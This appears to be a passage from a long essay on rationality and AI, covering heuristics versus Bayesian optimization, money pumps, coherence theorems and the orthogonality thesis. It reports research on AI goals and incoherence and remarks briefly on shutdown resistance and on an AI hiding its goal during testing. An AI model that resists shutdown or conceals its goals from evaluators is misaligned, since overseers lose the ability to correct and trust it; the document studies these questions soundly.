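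OpenAI's October release may contain a clearer case, a claimed proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, explain that mathematicians had been stuck because nobody could find a suitable formula to define the whole numbers within the fractions, and that the new proof doesn't need one. If the proof holds, a machine dropped an assumption about how to approach the problem. As of 10 October, the proof depended on two other results from the same release that nobody had confirmed. OpenAI tried about 4,000 problems and reported results on 372. Only 42% of those 372 came with a complete Lean proof, and OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs.

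None of this happened in a large world. The space of possible proofs is infinite, but people had fixed the question, the language and the rules for a valid step, and the checker never accepts a failed proof. Le Verrier had no comparable way to learn that his list of explanations was missing one, and his evidence for Vulcan looked much like his earlier evidence for Neptune. Someone also has to choose the problems. Adamczewski and Bloom state that their test measures the ability to solve problems, "not to find them". A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the open question and judge whether the answer matters, as SiliconANGLE (2026) noted of ten earlier results from OpenAI. Bloom recast one of Astra's disproofs in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points, because he found that more natural.

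The results therefore leave Jaeger and colleagues' claim about large worlds mostly untested. A better test would give a system observations but no list of questions, and check whether it detects that the accepted categories are wrong before anyone tells it.

They don't show that strong Bayesianism is right either. Astra's developers did not program it to update over a list of hypotheses, and nobody has shown that its ideas come from such a process. Even if machines turn out to be good at invention, Ngo and Chapman can still be right that Bayes' theorem doesn't explain it.

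## Can simple rules beat careful optimization?

Psychologists in one tradition argue that good decisions often depend on ignoring most of the available information, and that people who ignore it can be more accurate as well as faster. They reject the rationalist view that someone who has thought of the right hypotheses and gathered the relevant facts should then use all the facts and give each its proper weight.

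### Bounded and ecological rationality

The tradition began with Herbert Simon, an economist, psychologist and founder of AI. In the 1950s he proposed that people look for an option that is good enough rather than the best one, which he called satisficing. Someone selling a house might decide to accept the first offer above $400,000. To be sure of getting the best offer, the seller would have to know about buyers who haven't appeared yet. Satisficing is one form of what Simon called bounded rationality, which means deciding sensibly with limited time, knowledge and computing power.

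Simon's account of bounded rationality covered both the limits of the mind and the structure of the environment, but many economists and psychologists took up only the first. They treated bounded rationality as ordinary optimization that also accounts for the resources used in searching, so that a person stops looking when further search is no longer worth it. Simon rejected this reading, and so do the psychologists Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, because finding the exact stopping point can take more knowledge and calculation than solving the original problem.

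Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues in Berlin built on the second half. Ecological rationality is the fit between a way of deciding and the environment in which people use it. For example, a baseball outfielder could in theory calculate where a high ball will land from its speed, angle and spin and from the wind. Gigerenzer and Brighton explain in *Homo Heuristicus* (2009) that the outfielder can instead watch the ball and run at whatever speed keeps the angle of gaze constant. This rule works once the ball is high in the air, but it would be useless for predicting where a car will stop.

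A simple rule can still be hard to discover. Todd and Gigerenzer describe a procedure that the statistician Leo Breiman and his colleagues designed for heart attack patients. If the patient's systolic blood pressure has fallen below 91, the patient is at high risk. If not, a patient under 62.5 years old is at low risk, and an older one is at high risk only if the heart is beating abnormally fast. These three questions classified patients more accurately than some complex statistical methods. A doctor can apply them in seconds, but building such a procedure from patient records can take a lot of computing.

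### Take-the-best

The best-known rule in this research is take-the-best, which Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, tested against several standard statistical methods. It is for deciding which of two things scores higher on some measure, given a set of yes-or-no facts, or cues. Each cue has a validity: among past pairs in which only one of the two had the feature, the share in which that one scored higher. The rule has three steps:

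1. Check the cues in order of validity, starting with the highest.
2. Stop at the first cue that one option has and the other lacks.
3. Choose the option that has it.

Suppose a person wants to know which of two cities is larger. City A has a football team in the top division, but it is not a state capital and has no university. City B is a state capital with a university but has no top-division team. Say the validities are 95% for football, 80% for being a capital and 70% for a university (these numbers are invented). The person checks football first, chooses A and ignores the other two cues. If both cities had top teams, the person would go on to the second cue and choose B. Under a rival rule, tallying, every cue gets one vote whatever its validity, so the person would choose B in the original case by two votes to one.

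A Bayesian who treated the cues as independent evidence would multiply their odds. Football favours A by 19 to 1, while the other cues favour B by 4 to 1 and 7 to 3. Multiplying 19 × 1/4 × 3/7 gives odds of about 2 to 1 in favour of A, so ignoring the last two cues made no difference to the choice. If football's validity were 90%, the odds would be 9 × 1/4 × 3/7, or 0.96 to 1, and B would be slightly more likely. If the cues are independent, take-the-best therefore gives the same answers as weighing all the cues wherever each cue outweighs all the later ones combined.

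### Predicting new cases

Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein ran the main test in 1999. They collected 20 data sets on psychological, biological, social and economic questions, such as which of two Chicago high schools has the higher dropout rate. The rules competed with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that calculates the weights with which the cues best fit the data. Each method learned from part of a data set and then made choices about cases it had not seen. Todd and Gigerenzer give the averages:

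| Method | Cues used | Correct on known data | Correct on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Of the three methods, regression best fit the data it had learned from but was worst at predicting new cases. When Gigerenzer and Brighton's research group asked audiences to guess the result in advance, experienced decision theorists expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression.

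Take-the-best leads plain regression by only three points, and stronger methods than regression are available. In 2003 Nick Chater and colleagues compared take-the-best with a neural network and other flexible methods at judging which of two German cities is larger. It matched or beat them when the methods learned from up to 40% of the cities, and fell behind when they learned from more. Henry Brighton objected that the test rewarded memorization because it included the cities used for learning. When he tested the methods only on new cities, take-the-best won at every sample size. But in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (2018), Parpart, Jones and Love reanalysed one of the original 20 data sets, on house prices, and found that take-the-best beat regression with 20 training cases and lost to it with 100.

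An investor can divide money equally among the available assets, or can estimate each asset's average return, its volatility and how it moves with the others, and then calculate the best mixture. In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (2009), DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal compared equal division with 14 models for calculating the mixture, using seven data sets. None of the models was consistently better than equal division on return relative to risk, the guaranteed return an investor would accept instead of the gamble, or the amount of trading required. Analysts typically use five or ten years of data for their estimates. Using figures typical of the US stock market, the researchers calculated that the basic model would need about 250 years of data to beat equal division with 25 assets, and about 500 years with 50.

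*1/N* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2006), an earlier draft of the study, illustrates the problem with two assets that both return 8% a year on average, with equal volatility and a correlation of 0.99. The best mixture is half of each. But if the investor overestimates the first asset's return by just one percentage point, at 9%, the model's best mixture becomes 635% of the money in the first asset, with the extra 535% raised by borrowing and selling the second.

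"Optimal Versus Naive Diversification" uses equal division of money among assets as a minimum standard for cleverer methods, not as a recommended way to invest. According to the paper, optimization should do better when there are few assets, long records of past returns and a large potential gain over equal division. Finance researchers still disagree about how often those conditions hold, since optimization can do well for investors who have some ability to forecast returns.

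### Bias and variance

Statisticians explain such results by splitting a method's average squared error into three parts:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the gap between the truth and the method's average answer over all the samples it might have learned from. Variance is how much its answers change from one sample to another. Noise is the part of the outcome that no method can predict.

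Suppose the true average returns of two investments differ by 1 percentage point a year, and an estimate of the difference from a single year's returns has a standard deviation of 5 points. An investor who assumes there is no difference has a bias of 1 and no variance, for a squared error of 1. An investor who estimates the difference from n independent years of returns has no bias but a variance of 25/n, so the expected squared error falls from 25 after one year to 1 after 25 years. The investor who ignores the data is therefore more accurate on average for the first 25 years and less accurate after that.

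Flexible methods can fit a sample well and still predict poorly. Gigerenzer and Brighton fitted curves to samples of 30 daily temperatures from London in 2000. The more flexible the curve, the better it fitted the sample. But a fairly simple curve, a polynomial of degree 4, best predicted the temperatures on other days, because the more flexible curves also fitted random variation in the sample. They conclude that a mind does better with a toolbox of specialized, biased rules than with one general tool that has many adjustable parameters.

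Later work in machine learning has weakened that conclusion. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues showed in 2019 that as a model becomes more flexible, its error on new cases can rise and then fall again once it has more than enough parameters to fit its training data perfectly. Many large neural networks have this many parameters. A common explanation is that, of the many solutions that fit the data, training tends to find smooth ones. If so, the networks have a helpful bias too, but it comes from how they learn rather than from having few parameters. A general tool can therefore predict well, as long as something keeps it from relying on chance patterns in its data.

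### The Bayesian answer

For a Bayesian, that something is the prior, the probabilities an agent starts with. Ordinary regression in effect has no prior, so its failures are not failures of Bayesian reasoning. Suppose an investor knows that differences between such investments are usually around 1 point in either direction (formally, a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). By Bayes' theorem, the investor should then multiply the difference estimated from n years of data by n/(n + 25). After one year, the investor keeps only 1/26 of the estimate and has an expected squared error of 0.96, slightly better than the 1 from ignoring the data. After twenty-five years, the investor keeps half the estimate and has an expected squared error of 0.5, half that of ignoring the data or of trusting them completely.

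Parpart and colleagues showed that the simple rules themselves are extreme cases of this procedure. They start from ridge regression, which chooses the weights of the cues so as to minimize

squared prediction error + θ × (sum of the squared weights)

The second term penalizes large weights. It is equivalent to a prior that the weights are probably close to zero, and a larger θ makes this prior stronger. Suppose the reasoner also knows which way each cue points, for instance that a team higher in the league is at least as likely to win. As the prior becomes infinitely strong, the weights shrink towards zero but also become equal to one another. Choosing between two options depends only on the relative sizes of the weights, so the limit is tallying.

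Take-the-best needs a different prior, one that controls how much the reasoner considers overlap between cues. League position and goals scored, for example, give much of the same information. When this prior is infinitely strong, the reasoner treats every cue as if it were unrelated to the rest. To get take-the-best, Parpart and colleagues also add the instruction to follow whichever cue gives the strongest signal. With a majority vote instead, the same prior leads to tallying. The prior therefore explains why take-the-best ignores overlap, but not why it stops at one cue.

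They then tried priors of every strength on the 20 data sets from 1999. In all 20, some intermediate strength predicted better than either extreme, the simple rule or regression. They conclude that throwing information away is rarely if ever best, and that simple rules succeed because they resemble a good prior. This agrees with the statistician I. J. Good's 1967 argument that an ideal Bayesian never expects to do worse by looking at evidence when looking takes no money, time or effort.

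Both results depend on having the right model. Parpart and colleagues could find the best strength by comparing accuracy on the test cases, but a person facing a new problem has to choose one beforehand. In a large world, nobody can guarantee that the model includes the truth. Having a prior is not enough either. Several of the 14 portfolio models were Bayesian and designed to allow for errors in the estimates, but they didn't consistently beat equal division.

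### Counting the cost of thinking

Another Bayesian answer takes into account the time and computation that thinking requires. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, propose that psychologists explain how people think by asking what would make the best use of a limited brain. They take their standard for "best" from AI research on bounded optimality. A program is bounded-optimal for a particular machine if no other program the machine could run would perform better. Every machine has at least one such program, whereas no physical machine can run AIXI.

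For example, suppose you get 100 points for a correct answer and lose 1 point for each cue looked up. Take-the-best, with 71% accuracy and 2.4 cues, scores an average of 68.6 points. A hypothetical method that uses all 7.7 cues and is right 74% of the time scores 66.3, so take-the-best is the better choice. If you lose only half a point per cue, take-the-best scores 69.8 and the thorough method wins with 70.2. Lieder and Griffiths explain some well-known mental biases by this kind of trade-off between accuracy and effort. People who estimate a quantity by adjusting a first guess often stop too close to it, which can be sensible if each further adjustment takes time and improves the answer less than the one before.

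Lieder and Griffiths use the calculation to help researchers work out which strategies to expect. People would not need to do it while deciding, because evolution and learning might have given them those strategies. This differs from the view Simon rejected, in which the mind would have to optimize its own thinking. Researchers still have to measure how much time and effort each strategy takes, because simpler-looking strategies are not always easier to use. In *Fast or Frugal, but Not Both*, Bobadilla-Suarez and Love (2017) found that people were slower with take-the-best than with tallying and did worse with it under time pressure, although it uses less information. They attribute this to the effort of attending to one cue and ignoring the rest. The result reversed when they changed the display to make the relevant cue easier to find.

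### A theory that fits everything

If simple rules, full calculation and mental biases can all count as optimal, it is hard to say what behaviour would not. The psychologists Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis made this criticism in 2012, calling many Bayesian accounts of the mind "just-so stories". A researcher who builds such a model chooses the prior, the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis, and the utilities, and can change any of them afterwards if people's behaviour doesn't match the model. For example, if a patient refuses a biopsy after a positive test, an observer can suppose that the patient thought the disease very rare or didn't much mind the harm it could do, and either assumption makes the refusal optimal. In resource-rational analysis, the researcher can also adjust how much time and effort thinking is assumed to take.

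Matt Jones and Bradley Love argued in 2011 that Bayesian models explain too little about how the mind works. They objected to models that specify only the ideal solution to a problem, and wanted Bayesian researchers to commit to particular mental processes that experiments could test. They did not oppose Bayesian mathematics, and in 2018 they co-wrote the study that derived simple rules from strong priors.

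Thomas Griffiths, Chater and two colleagues replied to Bowers and Davis that the Bayesian approach is a framework for building theories, and that only the particular models built with it are true or false. They also denied claiming that people are optimal in general. The reply is reasonable, since experiments can't refute a mathematical framework like calculus either. But it means that a model's success is evidence only for that model, not for the claim that the mind as a whole is Bayesian.

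Bayesian models are most convincing when researchers fix the prior before they look at people's answers. In 2006 Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum asked people to make predictions such as a man's lifespan from his present age, or a film's total earnings from its earnings so far. They took the priors from real statistics. For most questions, the typical answer was close to the Bayesian one. Michael Mozer and colleagues then showed that a crowd of people who each remembered only a few cases could produce the same typical answers, so we can't tell from the match how any individual made the prediction.

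Evidence can also go against the simplest Bayesian model. When people lift two objects of equal weight, the smaller one feels heavier. People expect the larger object to be heavier, so combining that expectation with what they feel should make it seem heavier. In 2016 Megan Peters, Wei Ji Ma and Ladan Shams built a Bayesian model that produces the illusion by adding assumptions about how density varies with size. The model counts as a discovery, rather than a rescue of the Bayesian account, only if the new assumptions correctly predict something else.

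The theory of simple rules has a similar weakness. If the mind has many rules to draw on, a researcher can explain almost any choice by naming a rule that fits it. Lieder and Griffiths complain that psychologists have proposed so many rules of thumb that they often can't easily predict which one people will use in a new situation. Gigerenzer's group writes its rules precisely enough to run on a computer, but it also needs a theory of how people pick the right one.

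### The ideal and the method

The tests are strong evidence against full calculation as an all-purpose method, especially when it means estimating many quantities from little data, but they don't refute Bayesian rationality as an ideal. In the 20 data sets, a Bayesian with a well-chosen prior could have done better than the simple rules. The results in the table are also consistent with Yudkowsky's view, because he treats the ideal as a standard that no real mind reaches.

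This defence makes the ideal less useful as an account of intelligence, because much of the skill is now in having a prior that suits the environment. Bayes' theorem doesn't supply that prior, so it has to come from evolution, experience or a well-informed guess. Gigerenzer's question about which rules suit which environments is largely the same as asking which priors suit them, and his group has studied it in more detail than most defenders of the ideal.

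The amount of available data also affects how much a more powerful reasoner would gain. Crude rules do best when data are scarce, and their advantage usually shrinks as data accumulate. A machine with far more relevant experience than any person should therefore benefit from taking more of that experience into account. But in a financial crisis or a war with few precedents, much more computation might add little to a good rule of thumb.

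## Do more intelligent agents behave more like utility maximizers?

Rules of thumb can leave people with contradictory preferences. Many rationalists expect advanced AI to avoid such contradictions and behave as if it were maximizing the expected value of a single utility function. They call this property coherence. Their main argument is that an incoherent agent wastes things it values, and that a sufficiently intelligent agent would notice the waste and stop. If so, an AI with a slightly wrong goal might pursue it consistently and very effectively.

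### Money pumps

Suppose Anna prefers one bicycle to another when it is better on at least two of comfort, speed and looks. From best to worst, the bicycles rank red, green, blue for comfort; green, blue, red for speed; and blue, red, green for looks. Anna therefore prefers red to green, green to blue, and blue to red.

Anna owns a blue bicycle. A dealer offers her a green one in exchange for the blue one and $5, and she accepts. He then offers her a red one for the green one and $5, and finally the blue one for the red one and $5. She accepts each time, and ends up with the bicycle she started with and $15 less. The dealer can repeat this as long as her money lasts, which is why philosophers call it a money pump. No utility function fits Anna's preferences, because it would have to assign red a higher number than green, green a higher number than blue, and blue a higher number than red.

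In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah describes the general claim before criticizing what people infer from it. The claim is that anyone who departs from expected utility theory is following a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy never does worse and certainly does better in at least one situation. For Anna, the better strategy is to refuse all three trades.

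Yudkowsky argues more cautiously that strong enough optimization would remove any harmful inconsistency that people can easily spot, so people should not expect to predict a particular inconsistency in a very capable agent. But if Anna looks ahead and sees that the three trades lead back to the blue bicycle, she can refuse the first one and keep her circular preferences. Philosophers have designed more elaborate money pumps for people who look ahead, but these need extra assumptions about how such people plan.

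### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when an agent's preferences fit a utility function, including preferences between gambles. They used four conditions, or axioms, which the philosopher Elliott Thornley lists as completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. In plain words:

- **Completeness:** given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
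- **Transitivity:** if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z.
- **Independence:** if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a coin toss between X and Z to a coin toss between Y and Z. The same holds for any other odds that give Z the same chance in both gambles.
- **Continuity:** if the agent ranks X above Y and Y above Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good to it as Y.

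They proved that an agent meets all four conditions exactly when, for some utility function, it always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. Suppose Ben prefers the red bicycle to the green one and the green one to the blue one, and is indifferent between the green bicycle and a gamble with a 70% chance of red and a 30% chance of blue. If red has a utility of 1 and blue has 0, green must have 0.7. Ben would therefore trade the green bicycle for an 80% chance of red and a 20% chance of blue. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, like the zero point and the size of a degree on a thermometer.

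The theorem does not involve intelligence or money pumps. It also places no limits on what Ben wants, and he does not have to calculate anything. Applying it to advanced AI requires a separate argument that such AI will meet the four conditions.

### Any behaviour fits some utility function

Shah objects that maximizing a utility function is too easy. A robot that only twitches does it perfectly if its utility function assigns 1 to every history of the world in which it twitches exactly as it does, and 0 to all others. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* likewise argues that coherence rules out no observed behaviour, because the agent might value the exact history that occurred above every other. Even Anna might be coherent, if she wants to go round in circles with the dealer and thinks it worth $15.

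The LessWrong reply *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's logic but argues that it misses a connection between the theorem and goals. One way to restore a connection is to restrict what the utility function can depend on. If it can depend only on which bicycle Anna has and how much money she has, no utility function fits her trades. Another way is to use Yudkowsky's test of whether attributing a goal improves predictions. The robot fails this test because an observer can write down its utility function only after watching it twitch.

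Grace (2021) replies in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that the arguments describe a pressure, not a logical necessity. An agent that notices its preferences are causing it losses has a reason to change them. This is plausible, but the pressure does not determine which preferences the agent ends up with. Anna can stop the dealer from exploiting her by reversing any one of her three preferences, and none of these changes would give her ambitions larger than owning a bicycle.

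### Preferences with gaps

Thornley, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), disputes an earlier step in the argument. Thornley says no theorem proves that an agent risks following a dominated strategy unless it maximizes expected utility, though AI safety writers often cite theorems as proof of this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assumes completeness, which an agent can violate without being exploitable.

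For example, Clara cannot rank a bicycle against a guitar. She is not indifferent between them, because she still cannot rank them when $20 is added to the bicycle, even though she prefers the bicycle with $20 to the bicycle alone. No utility function fits these preferences. If the bicycle and the guitar had equal utility, she would be indifferent between them, and if their utilities differed, she would prefer the one with more.

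Clara could lose $20 by swapping the bicycle and $20 for the guitar, and then swapping the guitar for the bicycle alone. She can prevent this by never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Under this rule, once she has given up the bicycle and $20, she refuses the bicycle alone and keeps the guitar. She still doesn't rank bicycles against guitars, and on another day she might keep the bicycle instead.

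A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *There are no coherence theorems* said the title was wrong and asked for a more compelling case against completeness. Other readers replied that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is obviously a coherence theorem, since it derives a utility function from conditions that look reasonable. That part of the dispute is mostly about what counts as a coherence theorem, because Thornley does not deny von Neumann and Morgenstern's result. Clara's example shows why avoiding exploitation is not enough to establish completeness, the theorem's first condition.

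John Wentworth and David Lorell gave a more substantial reply in *Why Not Subagents?*, a 2023 LessWrong post. They treat an agent with gaps in its preferences as a committee in which every member can veto a trade. Suppose one trade would give the first member 10 units of value and cost the second 1, while another trade would do the reverse (these numbers are invented). The committee rejects both trades if it considers them separately. If the members agree beforehand to accept both, each gains 9. An agent whose members can make such deals therefore has a reason to fill in its gaps.

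That reason applies only if the agent can foresee the trades and commit itself, and if nothing in its training preserves the gaps in its preferences. Thornley has since proposed preserving them deliberately, by training AI systems to have no preference between being shut down sooner or later, so that they would not give anything up to prevent shutdown. Experiments are needed to find out whether more capable systems lose these gaps anyway.

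### Rankings of intelligence and coherence

The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) suspected that more intelligent agents are less coherent, and called this the hot mess theory of intelligence. To test it, he had four volunteers list machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and organizations. Five people then ranked all 60 entries by intelligence and six others ranked them by coherence. None of them knew his hypothesis. Among living creatures, organizations and models alike, the entries ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

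Sohl-Dickstein describes this as a pilot study. The raters were scientists who knew him. They mostly agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, and they may have confused complexity with incoherence. He points out that a crow might be as coherent as a sea anemone, but people understand fewer of the crow's actions.

His question to the raters also combined two different things: how well one fixed utility function explains the entity's behaviour, and how far the entity undermines itself. One fixed utility function explains the behaviour of a company with many unrelated aims poorly, but the company may pursue each aim efficiently. Someone who keeps making and breaking the same resolution is undermining themselves.

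Sohl-Dickstein inferred that a superhuman AI is unlikely to pursue a wrong goal single-mindedly. But he also noted that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its total capability times the fraction it uses coherently. An agent with 10 units of capability that uses 90% of them coherently has 9 effective units, while one with 100 units that uses half of them coherently has 50. One reader of the LessWrong copy of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* called his argument obviously wrong, because a less coherent agent can still harm a weaker one. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* recommends asking how much influence a system has over its environment instead.

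### Systematic and random errors

Sohl-Dickstein and four colleagues later looked for the same pattern in the behaviour of AI models. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave a model the same question at least 30 times and split its average error into squared bias and variance. The variation came from randomness in the model's answers and, in some tests, from the worked examples it saw beforehand, not from different training data. The measure is:

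error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

It is 0 if the model makes the same error every time, and 1 if its errors cancel out on average.

For example, suppose a model writes a program 30 times and 27 of the versions pass a certain test. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average is 0.9. The squared bias is (1 − 0.9)², or 0.01, and the variance is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09, so the error-incoherence is 0.09 / 0.10, or 90%. A worse model that passes 3 times out of 30 has a squared bias of 0.81 and the same variance, so its error-incoherence is 10%. On a single pass-or-fail test, error-incoherence always equals the pass rate, so a model can become more "incoherent" just by failing less often. Over many tests, the result also depends on how the failures are distributed.

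In the summer of 2025, the researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all of which are now old. The tasks included science and general knowledge questions, 500 software problems and questions about AI safety. Errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This partly reflects difficulty, since models think longer about harder questions. But among a model's attempts at the same question, the longer ones were still more incoherent, although about equally accurate. In one of the most extreme cases, Sonnet 4 changed its answer to a question about being disconnected nearly every time the researchers asked it.

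The effect of model size was less consistent. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were less incoherent on easy questions and somewhat more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, so the extra size helped them learn the goal more than it helped them reach it reliably.

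Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. In their example, an AI that is supposed to run a nuclear plant gets distracted by French poetry. They still worry about AI that coherently pursues a badly chosen goal its developers trained it to pursue.

A LessWrong post, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that a superintelligence could make hardly any errors and still count as incoherent because almost all of them were random. By the same measure, a broken model that always gives the same wrong answer is perfectly coherent. One commenter added that the best strategy in some games is to choose at random, which would count as variance. Another defended the study, arguing that a very capable system with the wrong goal should fail repeatedly in the same direction,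 so random failures are at least some evidence against that kind of system. This argument is fair for the tasks tested, but a system that hid its goal during testing would not show those consistent failures.

One of the researchers replied in the comments that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The team now describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent in its summary. The finding about longer tasks is much better supported than the claim that more intelligence reduces coherence.

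### Consistent answers about preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, found the opposite trend with a different method. They wrote descriptions of 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then showed 23 language models pairs of these outcomes and asked each model to choose the one it would prefer, answering only "A" or "B". They asked about each pair in both orders and combined the answers, because models sometimes favour an option for being listed first or second.

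To estimate utilities, they assumed that each outcome's utility varies randomly around an average, μ, with variance σ². The probability that a model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal curve. If the averages are 1 and 0 and each variance is 0.5, the model chooses x about 84% of the time. The better one set of averages and variances predicts a model's choices, the more coherent the researchers consider its preferences.

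Larger models fitted this pattern better and made more decisive choices. The researchers checked for circular preferences like Anna's by taking three outcomes at a time. If a model chose by tossing a fair coin for each pair, a quarter of these triples would be circular, since two of the eight possible sets of answers form a circle. In the largest models, fewer than 1% were circular. The researchers also asked open questions, such as which museum painting the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest estimated utility just over 60% of the time.

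Critics questioned whether the models understood the choices as intended. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist asked GPT-4o mini which outcome it preferred, a person being saved from death or itself receiving $30. It chose the money 68% of the time when the money was option B, but almost never when the money was option A. Averaging the two orders makes this look like a mild preference for saving the life. The model's explanations suggested that it was choosing which piece of news it would rather hear, not deciding whether someone lived. When nostalgebraist stated in each option what would not happen, the model chose to save the life more than 99.9% of the time in either order. Its preferences between people of different religions and nationalities also weakened.

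Mazeika replied that the model always saved the life when he tried the original question. He said his team had found its estimates stable under different wordings and during long programming tasks, although giving a model a different persona changed them. *Frontier LLM race sex exchange rates*, a later post about such estimates, still concludes that the prompt makes a huge difference. The low rate of circular preferences is good evidence that larger models give consistent answers within one format, but much weaker evidence that a single utility function guides what they do elsewhere.

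### What would settle the question

These results do not contradict one another, because the researchers measured different things:

| Study | What counts as coherent | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Sohl-Dickstein | People think the behaviour serves one goal and does not undermine itself | The behaviour itself |
| Hägele and colleagues | Errors are the same from one attempt to the next | Whether the errors serve a goal |
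| Mazeika and colleagues | Stated choices form a consistent ranking | Whether the model acts on the ranking in long tasks |

The same model could easily fit all three results. It might rank outcomes consistently when it has to answer with a single letter, lose track of what it is doing during a long task, and seem incoherent to people observing it.

None of the three studies tested for gaps like Clara's either. Mazeika and colleagues treated decisive answers as a sign of completeness, but a model that has to answer "A" or "B" has no way to answer that it has no ranking. Researchers could look for gaps by finding two outcomes that a model chooses equally often and then slightly improving one of them. If the model is indifferent, it should now choose the improved outcome more often. If it has no ranking, it may still choose each about half the time.

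A more decisive experiment would address Shah's objection by fixing in advance which outcomes the utility function can depend on. Researchers would estimate a model's utilities from one set of choices and use them to predict its actions in long tasks where its choices have real downsides, in differently worded situations, and in a series of trades like the dealer's. They would compare these predictions with those of a simpler account, such as that the model does whatever its training examples suggest in each situation. They would then repeat the experiment with more capable models, trained in similar ways because developers can also train for consistency directly.

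If the utility function predicted models' behaviour better as they became more capable, that would strongly support the rationalists' expectation. If more capable models achieved more but their choices still depended on wording and context, that would be strong evidence against it. More capable models might also learn to avoid every money pump while still having incomplete preferences, which Thornley thinks is possible.

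## Is choosing good goals part of intelligence?

An agent can have coherent preferences and still spend its life on something worthless. Expected utility theory doesn't treat this as a failing. Many critics think it is a failing of intelligence as well as of character, because a mind that never asks whether its goals are worth pursuing lacks an important part of reason, however well it pursues them.

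### Reason as a tool

David Hume defended the narrower view in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He argued that reason discovers what is true, and that a desire cannot be true or false because it is not a claim about the world. Reason can correct a desire only by correcting a belief behind it. Someone who wants a fruit because they think it is delicious will stop wanting it when they learn it isn't, and someone who has chosen a means that won't work can look for a better one. If no false belief is involved, Hume saw nothing contrary to reason in preferring the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. He did not approve of that preference, but he thought people condemn it through moral feeling rather than by reasoning.

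In *Economy and Society* (1922), the sociologist Max Weber distinguished two kinds of rational action. In instrumentally rational action, a person weighs means, ends and side effects. In value-rational action, a person does something for its own sake, whatever the consequences, like a captain who stays on a sinking ship out of duty. Weber's idea of instrumental rationality was broader than Hume's because it included weighing ends against each other. But Weber denied that science could establish which ultimate values are right.

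In *Eclipse of Reason* (1947), the philosopher Max Horkheimer distinguished "subjective reason", which people use to fit means to ends they take for granted, from "objective reason", which they use to judge whether the ends themselves are reasonable. He thought that modern societies had kept only subjective reason. With it, he argued, people can calculate how to achieve justice or oppression but cannot show that justice is better. This is a real limitation of the narrow view, but Horkheimer's argument does not answer Hume, who would ask how objective reason could show that justice is better.

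Paul Erickson and five co-authors describe a further narrowing in *How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind* (2013). During the Cold War, American mathematicians, economists and psychologists tried to reduce rationality to strict rules that a computer could follow without judgement. Many worked at or with the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, and some hoped that such rules would help prevent nuclear war. For example, a game theorist might draw up a table of what each superpower gains or loses if either one arms or disarms. Someone has to fill in the numbers before the calculation starts, so it cannot show whether either side wants the right things. Some of the founders of AI took part in this work. This history helps explain why the narrow definition seems natural to many AI researchers, but it doesn't show that the definition is wrong.

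### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) applied the narrow view of intelligence to machines. His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. For example, an AI might want to make as many paperclips as possible, and want money only to buy steel.

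Bostrom uses "intelligence" here to mean, roughly, skill at finding means to given ends. In that sense the thesis is hard to deny, since better planning helps with almost any goal, and AIXI would pursue whatever its designers rewarded. The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions, such as an agent whose goal is to be stupid. The thesis is only about which minds are possible, so it would still be true if developers managed to give every AI system humane goals.

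### One word with two meanings

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the standard case for AI as a threat to human survival uses "intelligence" in two senses. They reconstruct it like this:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

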